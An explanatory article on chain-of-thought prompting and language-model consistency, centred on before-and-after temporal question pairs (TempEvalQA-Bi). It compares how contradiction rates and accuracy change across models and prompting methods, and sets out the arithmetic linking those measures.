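# Chain-of-thought prompting, consistency and accuracy in language models

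## Step-by-step prompting and the kinds of consistency

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a large language model to write intermediate steps before its answer. The steps often make a model contradict itself less, but they do not always make its answers more accurate. In *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reported that, in one experiment, contradictions fell for every model they prompted this way, while accuracy fell for some models and improved little for GPT-4, the strongest they tested.

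Their experiment used pairs of questions about the same text. After an article on the Great Depression, for example, a model had to answer whether the depression started before the middle 1940s and, separately, whether it started after the middle 1940s. The two answers should be opposite. LLaMA-65B, an open model from Meta, answered "no" to both, even though it had written out its steps. Its steps for the "before" question correctly placed the middle 1940s later than September 1929 but ended in the wrong answer.

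In this field, consistency means agreement among a model's answers, whether or not they are true, while accuracy means agreement with an answer key. Both depend partly on how the model generates text in response to a question.

### From probabilities to an answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text written so far. A decoding method then picks one token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 is chosen about 30% of the time. The model then adds the chosen token to the text and computes new probabilities for the next position.

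Temperature controls how random sampling is. A temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the probability of "yes" rises to 0.69, and at temperature 2 it drops to 0.55. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same effect in longer texts, where a higher temperature allows lower-ranked tokens and widens the range of plausible continuations. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, and *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes that the output should then, in theory, be the same every time.

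In practice, results often vary even at temperature 0. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) found that accuracy varied across 20 runs of a college mathematics test, even with identical prompts, a fixed random seed and the same computing infrastructure. There is some disagreement about the cause. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) points to hardware effects such as parallel execution on graphics chips. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis from the company Thinking Machines Lab that attributes most of the variation to servers handling many users' requests in batches, because the batch size changes with the load and affects the result. Some models, including GPT-5 according to *Validating Formal Specifications*, also don't let the experimenter choose the temperature.

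### One question under three prompts

In direct answering, a model gives only the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares this with chain-of-thought prompting on a question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Both prompts began with a solved example about buying tennis balls. In the direct version, the example's solution was only "The answer is 11", and the model answered 27 apples. In the chain-of-thought version, the solution also showed the working (5 balls, two cans of 3, so 5 + 6 = 11). The model followed the same pattern, calculating 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the correct answer.

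This is few-shot prompting, meaning the prompt contains a few worked examples. For most of their arithmetic tests, Wei and colleagues wrote eight examples by hand and left the model unchanged. The benefit appeared only in very large models.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples. Their prompt would contain only the apple question, followed by "Let's think step by step." After the model writes its reasoning, a second prompt repeats that reasoning and adds an ending such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completes with a number. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the accuracy of a 2022 version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of grade-school word problems. Eight worked examples raised accuracy further,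 to 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K. But on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the same model's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6% with step-by-step prompting.

Qiu and colleagues combined the two techniques. In their direct prompt, they told the model to answer only yes or no. In their step-by-step prompt, they asked for explanations before the yes or no and included three worked questions about a Hungarian astronaut's career.

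Wei's group and Kojima's group both used greedy decoding, so each question produced one chain of thought and one answer. With sampling, the same prompt can produce many chains. Two chains may have almost no sentences in common and still reach the same answer, or they may diverge at one early step and reach different answers.

### Models that reason without being asked

A reasoning model is trained to produce a long chain of thought before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one way to train such a model. For R1-Zero, the first model in the paper, the company started with an existing language model, sampled 16 attempts at each problem, and rewarded each attempt for a correct final answer and for following a format that puts the reasoning first. It did not constrain the content of the reasoning. During training,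 the model's responses grew longer and began to include checks and alternative approaches. Its average accuracy on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1 went through further stages of training, partly to make the reasoning easier to read.

A prompted model imitates the look of worked solutions, whereas training a reasoning model reinforces whatever kinds of chain tended to end in correct answers. Neither of R1-Zero's two rewards compares the answers to related questions, so if such training also reduces contradictions between a "before" answer and an "after" answer, that is a by-product.

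With an ordinary model, experimenters can add or remove the step-by-step instruction and compare the results. A reasoning model writes its chain either way, so they have to use a control that the developer supplies. Some models have a switch between an instant and a thinking mode, and *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) used this switch on five of them. Others have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

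### Two meanings of "self-consistency"

Researchers use "self-consistency" to mean either a property of a model or a decoding method. Qiu and colleagues call a model self-consistent if its answers do not contradict one another. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) use the term for a method that samples several chains of thought for one question and returns the most frequent final answer. Calling the method "self-consistency voting" would reduce confusion.

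A model can use majority voting and still give inconsistent answers to related questions. Suppose it answers the "before" question and the "after" question 40 times each, and says "yes" 38 times to each. Voting returns "yes" to both, even though the two answers cannot both be true.

The property, in turn, comes in three kinds, which differ in what the experimenter changes between one question and the next.

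**Run-to-run consistency** is giving the same answer when the identical prompt is run again. A model that answers "9 apples" on one run and "27 apples" on the next lacks it. *LLM4Trust* (2026), a study of how well language models evaluate trust, measured it by running each test item five times and counting the items whose five outputs were not all identical. Lower temperatures produced fewer such items, but temperature had no clear relation to accuracy across the models. Measured consistency depends heavily on what counts as identical. *PromptResponse* (2026) reports that Atil and colleagues scored agreement of the raw text separately from agreement of the extracted answer. For chain-of-thought prompting, the extracted answer is the one to compare, because the wording of a long chain can vary in many places while the answer stays the same.

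An average can also stay stable while results on individual items vary. *Validating Formal Specifications* had GPT-5 write test cases for the same 43 software requirements in three runs. The overall success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the requirements.

**Paraphrase consistency** is giving the same answer to a question however it is worded. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, had models complete sentences such as "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on", where the missing word is a television network. A model that names two different networks is inconsistent. They stated that consistent answers need not be correct. They also allowed for answers that differ without conflicting, such as a city and its country as someone's birthplace.

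**Logical consistency** means giving answers to related questions that can all be true together. The before-and-after pair tests this. Its two questions differ in meaning as well as wording, so matching answers may be inconsistent. A model that says "yes" to both has contradicted itself.

A model can have one kind of consistency without the others. Under perfectly deterministic greedy decoding, LLaMA-65B would answer "no" to both Depression questions every time, so it would be consistent from run to run but logically inconsistent on that pair. Randomness also distorts measurements of the other two kinds. If a model says "yes" to a question with probability 0.7 on each independent run, two runs of the identical prompt agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If single sampled answers to two paraphrases also disagreed 42% of the time, that would show nothing about the effect of wording. Faghih,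 Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore used deterministic decoding in *Same Question, Different Answers* when they put paraphrased questions to 13 models. Wording still affected whether the models answered correctly. In the worst case, a very small model on GSM8K, nearly 48% of the sets of paraphrases got both correct and incorrect answers.

### A formal definition and two ways to fail it

Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, restated the usual definition in symbols. Let g(p) be the text that a model produces by greedy decoding from prompt p, and let ∼ mean "has the same meaning as". The model is self-consistent if, for all prompts p and q,

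p ∼ q implies g(p) ∼ g(q).

Equivalent prompts must receive equivalent answers. Paraphrase consistency is the simplest case. Run-to-run consistency is not an issue under greedy decoding, which in theory gives one output per prompt. The "before" and "after" questions are not equivalent, so the answer to one must be compared with the negation of the answer to the other. The condition does not require answers to be true, so a program that gave the same answer to every prompt would satisfy it.

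Chen and colleagues then tested two less obvious kinds of consistency. One, *hypothetical consistency*, is a model's ability to predict what it would output in another context. They showed a model the opening of a passage and asked it to pick its own continuation from five options. Three of the others came from other models and one from the original text, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time. On Wikipedia passages, davinci-003, the largest of the four GPT-3 models in the main test, picked its own continuation 26% to 31% of the time, and the three smaller models did no better than chance. GPT-4 later reached about 60% on everyday dialogues when the continuations were six words long.

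*Compositional consistency* means that a model gives the same result when part of a problem is replaced with the model's own answer to that part. For example, a model that answers 6 to 2 × 3 should give the same result for (2 × 3) + (6 / 2) and 6 + (6 / 2). On randomly generated arithmetic of this sort, GPT-4 and davinci-003 were the most consistent models tested, but both passed less than half the time. In 90% of the arithmetic failures, the model answered the part correctly but still gave two different totals. The models answered directly, so they had to keep track of the intermediate result without writing it down in a chain of thought.

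### Measures with and without an answer key

Chen's compositional score also requires the answer to the part to be correct, so an experimenter cannot compute it from the model's answers alone. They found that compositional consistency rises almost linearly with correctness across models, but some of that relation arises because the score itself requires a correct answer.

Many consistency measures need no answer key. Elazar and colleagues' main score is the share of paraphrase pairs on which a model's predictions match. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* measured paraphrase consistency for moral verdicts, which have no agreed key. Each of the five models gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten reworded pairs, though ten pairs give only a very rough estimate. Other measures count a group of questions as passed only if every answer is correct. Elazar and colleagues call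 theirs "Consistent-Acc", and Faghih and colleagues call theirs "reliable capability".

Faghih and colleagues also used an intermediate measure. They graded each answer to factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and looked for differences in the grades. Two different wrong answers therefore counted as agreement. When they compared the numbers that models gave as answers to mathematics problems, they found variation that right-or-wrong grading had hidden.

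| Measure | A set of paraphrases passes if | Same wrong answer throughout | Different wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (Elazar and colleagues) | the answers match | passes | fails |
| Same grade throughout (Faghih and colleagues, factual questions) | the grades match | passes | passes |
| Consistent-Acc (Elazar and colleagues) | every answer is correct | fails | fails |
| Reliable capability (Faghih and colleagues) | every answer is correct | fails | fails |

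Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always gives the most common answer for a type of fact, whatever the subject of the sentence. It scored 100% for consistency and 23.1% for both accuracy and Consistent-Acc. Google's language model BERT-large scored 61.1% for consistency, 48.1% for accuracy and 29.5% for Consistent-Acc. The baseline therefore ranks far above BERT-large on consistency, which is measured without an answer key, but below it on the strict measure, Consistent-Acc.

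A group passes a strict measure only if every answer in it is correct, so with groups of equal size the share that passes can never exceed question accuracy, the share of single questions answered correctly. A model therefore cannot combine a high strict score with low accuracy, as the baseline does with high agreement. Strict measures also miss one of the most important changes here, a shift to answers that are consistently wrong, meaning that they agree with one another and are all false. Suppose a model first answers one question of a pair correctly and the other wrongly, then gives matching wrong answers to both after writing out its steps. Agreement rises and question accuracy falls, but the strict score stays at zero. A strict score can still move in the opposite direction from question accuracy. If three half-right pairs become one fully right pair and two fully wrong ones, the strict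 score rises from zero to a third while question accuracy falls from a half to a third.

Qiu and colleagues reported one measure of each type. Their inconsistency rate is the share of question pairs on which a model's two answers contradict each other, and it can be calculated without an answer key. What they call accuracy is paired accuracy, the share of pairs on which both answers are correct. In one of their examples, about a data breach at a restaurant chain, GPT-4's answers to both versions of the question say that the company found out which restaurants were affected after it returned to secure card processing. The answers agree but the key marks both as wrong, so the pair lowers paired accuracy without raising the inconsistency rate. The key may be wrong here, because the article dates the secure processing from June 11 and the company's confirmation of the breach to June 13, which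 gives some support to GPT-4's order.

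## The before-and-after test: fewer contradictions, sometimes lower accuracy

The before-and-after questions come from QA TempEval, a 2015 competition for programs that work out the order of events in a text. Its test set had 294 questions about 30 plain texts, ten each from news, Wikipedia and blogs, according to *Extracting Temporal and Causal Relations between Events* (2016). *Temporal Information Extraction for Question Answering Using Syntactic Dependencies* (2017) points out that the right answer to the vast majority was "yes". That made the test hard for the programs of the time, which had to establish one specific relation out of about a dozen before they could answer "yes", but a language model could score very well by answering "yes" to everything.

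Qiu and colleagues removed this shortcut by pairing the questions. They kept the ones that ask whether one event came before or after another, then added a copy of each with "before" and "after" swapped and the yes-or-no answer reversed. The new test, TempEvalQA-Bi, has 224 pairs, or 448 questions. A model that always answers "yes" gets half of the questions right but no complete pair, and it contradicts itself on every pair. A model that guesses at random would get 25% of pairs right and contradict itself on 50%.

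Reversing the answer is only guaranteed to be correct when the original answer is "yes". If a wedding came after a move, it did not come before the move. But if the wedding did not come after the move, the two might have happened at the same time, so the answer to the "before" question could also be "no". Most of the original answers are "yes", so this probably affects few pairs.

### Results with direct answers

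Qiu and colleagues had the GPT models write answers with greedy decoding. For the LLaMA models, they compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the end of the prompt and took the more probable word as the answer, so these models did not write anything. They averaged the LLaMA results over three wordings of the prompt.

| Model | Paired accuracy, no examples | Inconsistency rate, no examples | Paired accuracy, with examples | Inconsistency rate, with examples |
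|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64.29% | 31.25% | 67.41% | 27.23% |
| LLaMA-2-chat-70B | 38.54% | 58.03% | 46.42% | 48.96% |
| text-davinci-003 (GPT-3) | 27.68% | 69.64% | 33.93% | 62.05% |
| LLaMA-65B | 14.14% | 83.48% | 31.99% | 60.42% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 6.55% | 92.41% | 29.76% | 65.77% |
| LLaMA-7B | 3.42% | 94.79% | 3.27% | 94.94% |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.60% | 97.77% | 0.60% | 99.25% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

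Even with worked examples in the prompt, only GPT-4 and LLaMA-2-chat-70B contradicted themselves less often than random guessing would. LLaMA-13B contradicted itself 99.25% of the time because swapping "before" and "after" almost never changed its answer. Qiu and colleagues concluded that contradictions were the main cause of the low scores.

Training a model for conversation helped a lot. With worked examples, LLaMA-2-chat-70B, which Meta trained further on dialogue and human feedback, got 46.42% of pairs right, compared with 29.76% for the plain LLaMA-2-70B. The examples more than doubled LLaMA-65B's paired accuracy, but they didn't help the two smallest LLaMA models in the table, and GPT-4 got only seven more pairs right with them.

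### Adding the written steps

Qiu and colleagues then compared these few-shot prompts with chain-of-thought prompts. Both kinds contained worked examples, so the examples alone should not explain a difference. Their conference poster lists the 12 models: GPT-4, ten LLaMA and LLaMA-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B further trained to follow instructions.

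The inconsistency rate fell for all 12 models, but paired accuracy also fell for at least three of them (LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-2-70B and LLaMA-2-chat-70B). GPT-4 improved only marginally. The paper and the poster show these results as bars without printed values, so readers can see the direction of each change but not its exact size. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) kept the conclusion that written steps help only to a limited degree when they published the work as *Are Large Language Model Temporally Grounded?* at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

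Some chains show how contradictions survive. In the worked examples about the Hungarian astronaut, the steps mostly give a date for each event and then compare the dates. LLaMA-65B imitated this pattern on the article about the restaurant data breach, where the questions ask whether the company identified the affected restaurants before or after it began processing cards securely. The model dated the identification between October 2013 and June 11, 2014 for the "before" question, but June 13 for the "after" question. It answered "yes" both times, and each answer fits the date in its own chain. Each question was in a separate prompt, so the model did not have access to the date from the other chain.

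LLaMA-65B also used the pattern where it did not fit. A blogger had written that she and her husband dated for over four years before they married in July. When asked whether the wedding came before the dating, the model wrote that the wedding was in July, that the dating came earlier, and that "July is before getting married", then correctly answered "no". Both its answers on this pair were right, so the pair counts as a success even though one of the steps makes no sense.

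### Problems with the comparison

Qiu and colleagues report a marginal improvement for GPT-4, but in a later discussion of training data they cite the same chart and write that chain-of-thought prompting does not increase the model's self-consistency. The most likely explanation is that the improvement was so small that they treated it as no change.

A very small change would mean little on a test of this size, where each pair counts for 0.45 percentage points. If the written steps changed the outcome on 20 pairs but had no real tendency to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would still happen about half the time, and a 12–8 split would move paired accuracy by 1.8 points. The pairs also share at most 30 texts, so a model that misreads one article may fail several pairs at once. LLaMA-7B had very little accuracy to lose, because its average paired accuracy with examples was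 3.27%, or about seven pairs.

The scoring of the LLaMA models is a more serious problem. The main direct results come from comparing two probabilities, whereas the published chains of thought end in a written "yes" or "no". Qiu and colleagues do not state which kind of direct score they used in the chain-of-thought chart, or how they extracted an answer from each chain. If they compared written answers with probability scores, they changed the scoring method as well as the prompting method.

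The scoring method can change the results considerably. In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues scored the LLaMA models' direct answers both ways. On one wording of the prompt with examples, LLaMA-2-70B got 26.78% of pairs right when scored by probability but 14.29% when scored on its written answers. On another wording, LLaMA-65B dropped from 30.36% to 5.36%. They say that both methods show the same trend, and LLaMA-2-chat-70B's two scores were nearly equal on two of the three wordings. But gaps of 12 and 25 points are large enough to hide an effect of the written steps or be mistaken for one.

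Qiu and colleagues probably left out pairs without a clear "yes" or "no" when they calculated inconsistency, but counted them as wrong when they calculated accuracy. In the appendix, one inconsistency rate for LLaMA-2-70B's written answers is 44.44%, which cannot be a share of 224 pairs, since 99 pairs would be 44.20% and 100 would be 44.64%. Several other inconsistency rates for written answers don't fit 224 pairs either, although the accuracy figures beside them do.

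If Qiu and colleagues scored the chains in the same way, the scoring could account for part of their finding. Suppose a model contradicts itself on 60 of 100 pairs and gets 35 right. With written steps, 20 of the contradictory pairs and 5 of the correct ones end without a clear answer, and the other answers stay the same. The inconsistency rate falls from 60% to 53% (40 of the remaining 75), and paired accuracy falls from 35% to 30% (30 of all 100). Qiu and colleagues do not report how many chains lacked a clear answer, so we can't tell how much the scoring contributed. A real shift to answers that agree but are wrong would also lower both rates.

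### What Qiu and colleagues inferred

Qiu and colleagues took the results as a sign that language models, as currently trained and run, may struggle with complex temporal reasoning that requires consistency. The results from direct prompting support this well for the models of 2023, since nearly all of them did worse than guessing. The chain-of-thought results support it less well because they come from only one yes-or-no test. Qiu and colleagues did not try chain-of-thought prompting on their other two tests, which cover common sense about time and putting events in order.

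The researchers' own explanation is also specific to time. In the original competition's training articles, only 55.98% of 3,333 event pairs appear in the order in which they happened, so sentence order gives a model little help in learning which event came first. Only two of the 756 tasks in one of the largest public collections of instruction-training tasks were about time. If models contradict themselves about "before" and "after" because they saw few good examples of temporal order, the experiment is weak evidence about contradictions in arithmetic or factual questions.

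They also suggested, but did not test, that models might need perception and action in a physical or simulated environment to improve much further.

### The same test on newer models

Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, ran TempEvalQA-Bi on four newer models: Meta's Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. They kept the questions about the Hungarian astronaut as worked examples. With or without steps, every model used greedy decoding and wrote its answer after the words "Final answer:", which avoids the mismatch between written answers and probability scores.

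Kim and Hwang added two other tests, TRACIE and MCTACO. TRACIE asks about events that a short story does not state directly. In one story, a man's baseball cap falls off on a roller coaster and he finds it after the ride. The model must judge whether he started looking for it after he got off. MCTACO asks questions such as how long something lasts or how often it happens. Kim and Hwang turned each of its multiple-choice options into a separate yes-or-no question.

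Each cell in the table gives the result with direct answers, then the result with written steps. Accuracy here is question accuracy, so it is not comparable with the paired accuracy that Qiu and colleagues reported.

| Model | TempEvalQA-Bi accuracy | TempEvalQA-Bi inconsistency | TRACIE accuracy | TRACIE inconsistency | MCTACO accuracy | MCTACO inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 65.4 → 69.6% | 57.6 → 50.0% | 57.4 → 63.0% | 75.2 → 56.0% | 77.7 → 77.6% | 59.8 → 63.4% |
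| Llama-3-70B | 76.6 → 80.4% | 39.7 → 31.3% | 79.9 → 80.1% | 29.6 → 31.8% | 85.2 → 85.9% | 43.5 → 46.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.8 → 81.3% | 36.6 → 29.0% | 74.6 → 73.2% | 38.2 → 42.7% | 76.0 → 80.9% | 65.8 → 58.9% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 90.4% | 20.1 → 17.4% | 80.1 → 80.2% | 27.0 → 32.4% | 79.7 → 84.4% | 60.5 → 49.7% |

On TempEvalQA-Bi, chain-of-thought prompting lowered inconsistency and raised accuracy for all four models. This matches the drop in contradictions that Qiu and colleagues found, but not the drop in accuracy. Better models, the uniform scoring, or both may explain the difference. The gains are small. GPT-4o's inconsistency fell from 20.1% to 17.4%, a difference of six pairs out of 224, and Kim and Hwang ran each condition once.

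On the other two tests, contradictions often became more common. GPT-4o's inconsistency on TRACIE rose from 27.0% to 32.4% while its accuracy barely changed, and Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o-mini also became more inconsistent there. Across all three tests, inconsistency fell in seven of the twelve comparisons and rose in five. The TRACIE result may be because a model has to fill in unstated events, and it can do so differently in two separate chains.

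Kim and Hwang define inconsistency more broadly than Qiu and colleagues. They count a group of related questions as inconsistent if at least one answer is wrong, so a pair of wrong answers that agree with each other would also count. On MCTACO, where a group can have up to 19 answers, a single mistake makes the whole group inconsistent, which helps explain why the rates are so high. For TempEvalQA-Bi, they say the test itself provides the measure, so they may have used the original definition there.

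On TempEvalQA-Bi, paired accuracy rose for all four models under either definition. Under the broad definition, every consistent pair is fully correct, so GPT-4o's paired accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.6%. Under the original definition, each contradictory pair contains exactly one right answer, and the same figures imply a rise from about 76% to 82%. All of these GPT-4o figures are well above GPT-4's 67.41%.

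### Voting, reflection and debate

Kim and Hwang also tried self-consistency voting with 40 sampled chains per question. On TempEvalQA-Bi, voting lowered GPT-4o-mini's inconsistency from 29.0% with a single chain to 21.9%, and GPT-4o's from 17.4% to 14.7%. It also raised both models' accuracy. Llama-3-8B's inconsistency hardly changed, going from 50.0% to 49.6%. They did not run voting on Llama-3-70B because of the amount of computation required.

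Voting had little effect on TRACIE, where GPT-4o's inconsistency was still 31.4%, compared with 27.0% for direct answers. On MCTACO, voting left GPT-4o's inconsistency at 49.7% and lowered its accuracy from 84.4% to 82.9%.

Another method, reflection, has the model review its first answer and revise it. It worked well for GPT-4o on TempEvalQA-Bi, with 93.1% accuracy and 11.2% inconsistency. For Llama-3-8B, it produced the pattern that Qiu and colleagues had described. Compared with direct answers, inconsistency fell from 57.6% to 44.6%, and question accuracy fell from 65.4% to 63.6%. On either definition of inconsistency, these figures imply that the share of pairs with two wrong answers more than doubled. A debate between three copies of GPT-4o also reduced inconsistency to 11.2%, but its accuracy was 90.8%, about the same as with a single chain.

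### Asking the opposite question first

Kim and Hwang's own method, counterfactual-consistency prompting, makes the model consider the opposite question before it answers. The method uses three prompts:

1. The model rewrites the question so that its meaning in time changes. "Did they get married after they moved to Maine?" becomes "Did they get married before they moved to Maine?" For questions about duration, the model might change "1 year" to "centuries".
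2. The model reads the article and answers the rewritten question, with a short explanation.
3. With that answer still in the conversation, the model answers the original question.

Kim and Hwang write the last step as a mathematical function that reweights the possible answers using the model's answers to both questions. In practice, the model does this itself when it reads its earlier answer. No separate program checks that the two answers are opposites, so the model can disregard a mistake it made on the rewritten question.

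The method gave the best results of any tested on TempEvalQA-Bi. GPT-4o's inconsistency fell to 8.0%, or 18 pairs, and its accuracy rose to 93.8%. GPT-4o-mini reached 19.6% inconsistency and 88.8% accuracy. Llama-3-70B reached 19.2% inconsistency and 87.3% accuracy, and Llama-3-8B reached 32.7% and 75.9%. On TRACIE, where written steps had made GPT-4o more inconsistent, the method cut its inconsistency to 17.6% and raised its accuracy to 85.8%. On MCTACO, GPT-4o reached 35.0% inconsistency and 90.4% accuracy with the method.

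TempEvalQA-Bi suits this method especially well because the rewritten question is usually the other half of the test pair. However, the "before" and "after" questions each start their own conversation, and the score depends only on the two final answers. Giving opposite answers within one conversation therefore doesn't earn credit by itself, and a model can still contradict itself across the two conversations, as GPT-4o did on some pairs.

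Kim and Hwang tested which parts of the method matter. With Llama-3-8B, answering only the opposite question and flipping the result did worse than the full method on both TempEvalQA-Bi and TRACIE, so the final look at the original question helps. Llama-3-8B was most consistent with one opposite question and less consistent with three, five or seven. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the opposite question and answered within the same prompt, most of the benefit on TempEvalQA-Bi disappeared. Its inconsistency was 27.7% and its accuracy 80.8%, close to the 29.0% and 81.3% it reached with ordinary written steps.

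The method also helps much less when questions depend on explicit dates. On TimexNLI, which tests the ordering of time expressions, Llama-3-8B was 74.0% accurate with ordinary written steps but only 67.3% with counterfactual-consistency prompting, slightly below its 68.0% with direct answers. GPT-4o-mini scored about 90% with either method. Kim and Hwang attribute this to the arithmetic that dates require, which an opposite question does not provide.

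### Other tests of temporal order

Written steps have had mixed results on other temporal tasks too. In *NARRATIVE-OF-THOUGHT*, Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang (2024) gave models a shuffled list of events and asked for a graph showing which events come before which. They scored the graphs with F1, which rewards correct relations and penalises wrong ones. Averaged over three datasets, chain-of-thought prompting lowered F1 from 21.7 to 20.0 for Gemma-7B and from 29.5 to 28.5 for Mistral-7B, but raised it from 24.7 to 30.0 for Llama-3-8B. Zhang and colleagues cite *TIMEBENCH* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) as an earlier case in which written steps did not help with temporal reasoning.

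They instead had the model first write a short story linking the events in order, and then produce the graph. With good example stories in the prompt, Llama-3-8B's average F1 score rose to about 42, compared with 30.0 with ordinary written steps. The kind of text a model writes before its answer can therefore matter as much as whether it writes any.

Models from 2026 still make mistakes about "before" and "after" on other tests. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy on before-and-after pairs was lower when a story told the later event first. GPT-6-Luna's accuracy fell from 43.6% when the story followed the order of events to 28.2% when it reversed them, and Gemini's fell from 45.0% to 21.4%. These figures are not comparable with scores on TempEvalQA-Bi, because the task uses a richer set of time relations instead of yes-or-no answers. Gemini's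 accuracy also dropped sharply whenever the list of events accompanying the story was out of chronological order, which suggests that the model relied partly on an event's position in the list.

Contradictions also persist. *Beyond Timestamps* (2026) had models answer questions about time and judge whether statements about time were true, then measured how often the two results agreed. There were notable discrepancies, especially on questions about numbers and intervals. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen, 2026) found that in longer conversations, models often drifted from the year under discussion to the present day, even when they had learned the right facts.

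## How inconsistency and accuracy are related arithmetically

The two questions in a before-and-after pair have opposite correct answers, so a model that answers "yes" or "no" to each can produce only four combinations. Suppose the first event really did come before the second:

| Answer to "before" | Answer to "after" | Do the answers contradict each other? | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | 2 |
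| yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| no | no | yes | 1 |
| no | yes | no | 0 |

Let C be the share of pairs with two correct answers (the paired accuracy), I the share with contradictory answers (the inconsistency rate), and W the share with two wrong answers. The pairs in W are consistently wrong, because the model's answers agree on the wrong order of events. Every pair belongs to exactly one of these groups, so

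C + I + W = 100%.

Qiu and colleagues reported C and I but not W, which we can get by subtraction. With worked examples and direct answers, GPT-4 had a C of 67.41% and an I of 27.23%, which leaves 5.36% for W. Of the 224 pairs, 151 were right, 61 were contradictory and 12 were consistently wrong.

Because the three shares always add up to 100%, a change in one has to show up in the others:

change in C = −(change in I) − (change in W).

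Without worked examples, GPT-4 got 144 pairs right, contradicted itself on 70 and got 10 entirely wrong. With the examples, it contradicted itself on nine fewer pairs but got only seven more right, because the number it got entirely wrong rose by two.

These are net changes, and individual pairs may have moved in both directions. Faghih and colleagues found many such offsetting changes when they reworded questions. On a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o's accuracy was 79.2% both on the original wordings and when they took the most common grade across each problem's rewordings, yet the two grades differed on 9.7% of the problems. If the only grades were right and wrong, half of those problems must have gone from right to wrong and half from wrong to right.

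### When contradictions and accuracy fall together

With chain-of-thought prompting, both I and C fell for LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-2-70B and LLaMA-2-chat-70B. If every answer was a clear "yes" or "no", W must have risen by the sum of the two falls, so consistently wrong pairs increased by more than contradictions decreased.

The chart by Qiu and colleagues does not give the size of the increase in W, but we can estimate its starting value. If the chart uses the same scores as the main results, W with direct answers and worked examples was 1.79% for LLaMA-7B, 4.47% for LLaMA-2-70B and 4.62% for LLaMA-2-chat-70B. If, for example, LLaMA-2-70B's contradictions then fell by 10 percentage points and its paired accuracy by 3, its W would have risen by 13 points to about 17.5%, almost four times its starting value.

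Chains that end without a clear answer create a fourth group, U, for pairs in which at least one answer is missing or unreadable. The sum becomes C + I + W + U = 100%, so subtracting C and I from 100% gives W + U. If the three LLaMA models' direct answers were all clear, the reported falls prove only that W + U rose.

The difference can be large. In one test of LLaMA-2-70B's written direct answers, Qiu and colleagues reported a paired accuracy of 0.9%, which is two of 224 pairs, and an inconsistency rate of 44.44%. Subtracting both figures from 100% would make about 55% of the pairs consistently wrong. But 44.44% is four ninths, so the inconsistency rate may cover only nine pairs that had two clear answers. If so, four of those pairs were contradictory, two were right and three were consistently wrong. W would then be 1.3%, and U would be 96%.

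Missing answers may also have affected LLaMA-7B's chain-of-thought result. When answering directly, the model gave contradictory answers on about 213 pairs and got about seven pairs right. If the written steps had only made its answers more random, about half of the pairs that stopped being contradictory would have become right, and paired accuracy would have risen instead of falling. If contradictions fell sharply without adding right pairs, either the steps repeatedly led the model to the wrong order or many chains had no clear answer. Missing answers seem the simpler explanation, but if contradictions fell by only a few pairs, chance could account for the result.

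### Paired accuracy and question accuracy

Each contradictory pair contains exactly one right answer. The share of single questions that a model answers correctly is therefore

question accuracy = C + I/2.

For GPT-4 with worked examples, this comes to 67.41% + 13.62% = 81.03%, or 363 of the 448 questions. Replacing I with 100% − C − W gives another form of the same equation:

question accuracy = 50% + (C − W)/2.

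So a model does better than chance on single questions only if it gets more pairs entirely right than entirely wrong. The table applies this to direct answers with worked examples. W and question accuracy follow from the C and I that Qiu and colleagues reported. The last two rows show hypothetical models that ignore the question.

| Model | Both right (C) | Contradictory (I) | Both wrong (W) | Question accuracy |
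|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.41% | 27.23% | 5.36% | 81.0% |
| LLaMA-2-chat-70B | 46.42% | 48.96% | 4.62% | 70.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 29.76% | 65.77% | 4.47% | 62.6% |
| LLaMA-65B | 31.99% | 60.42% | 7.59% | 62.2% |
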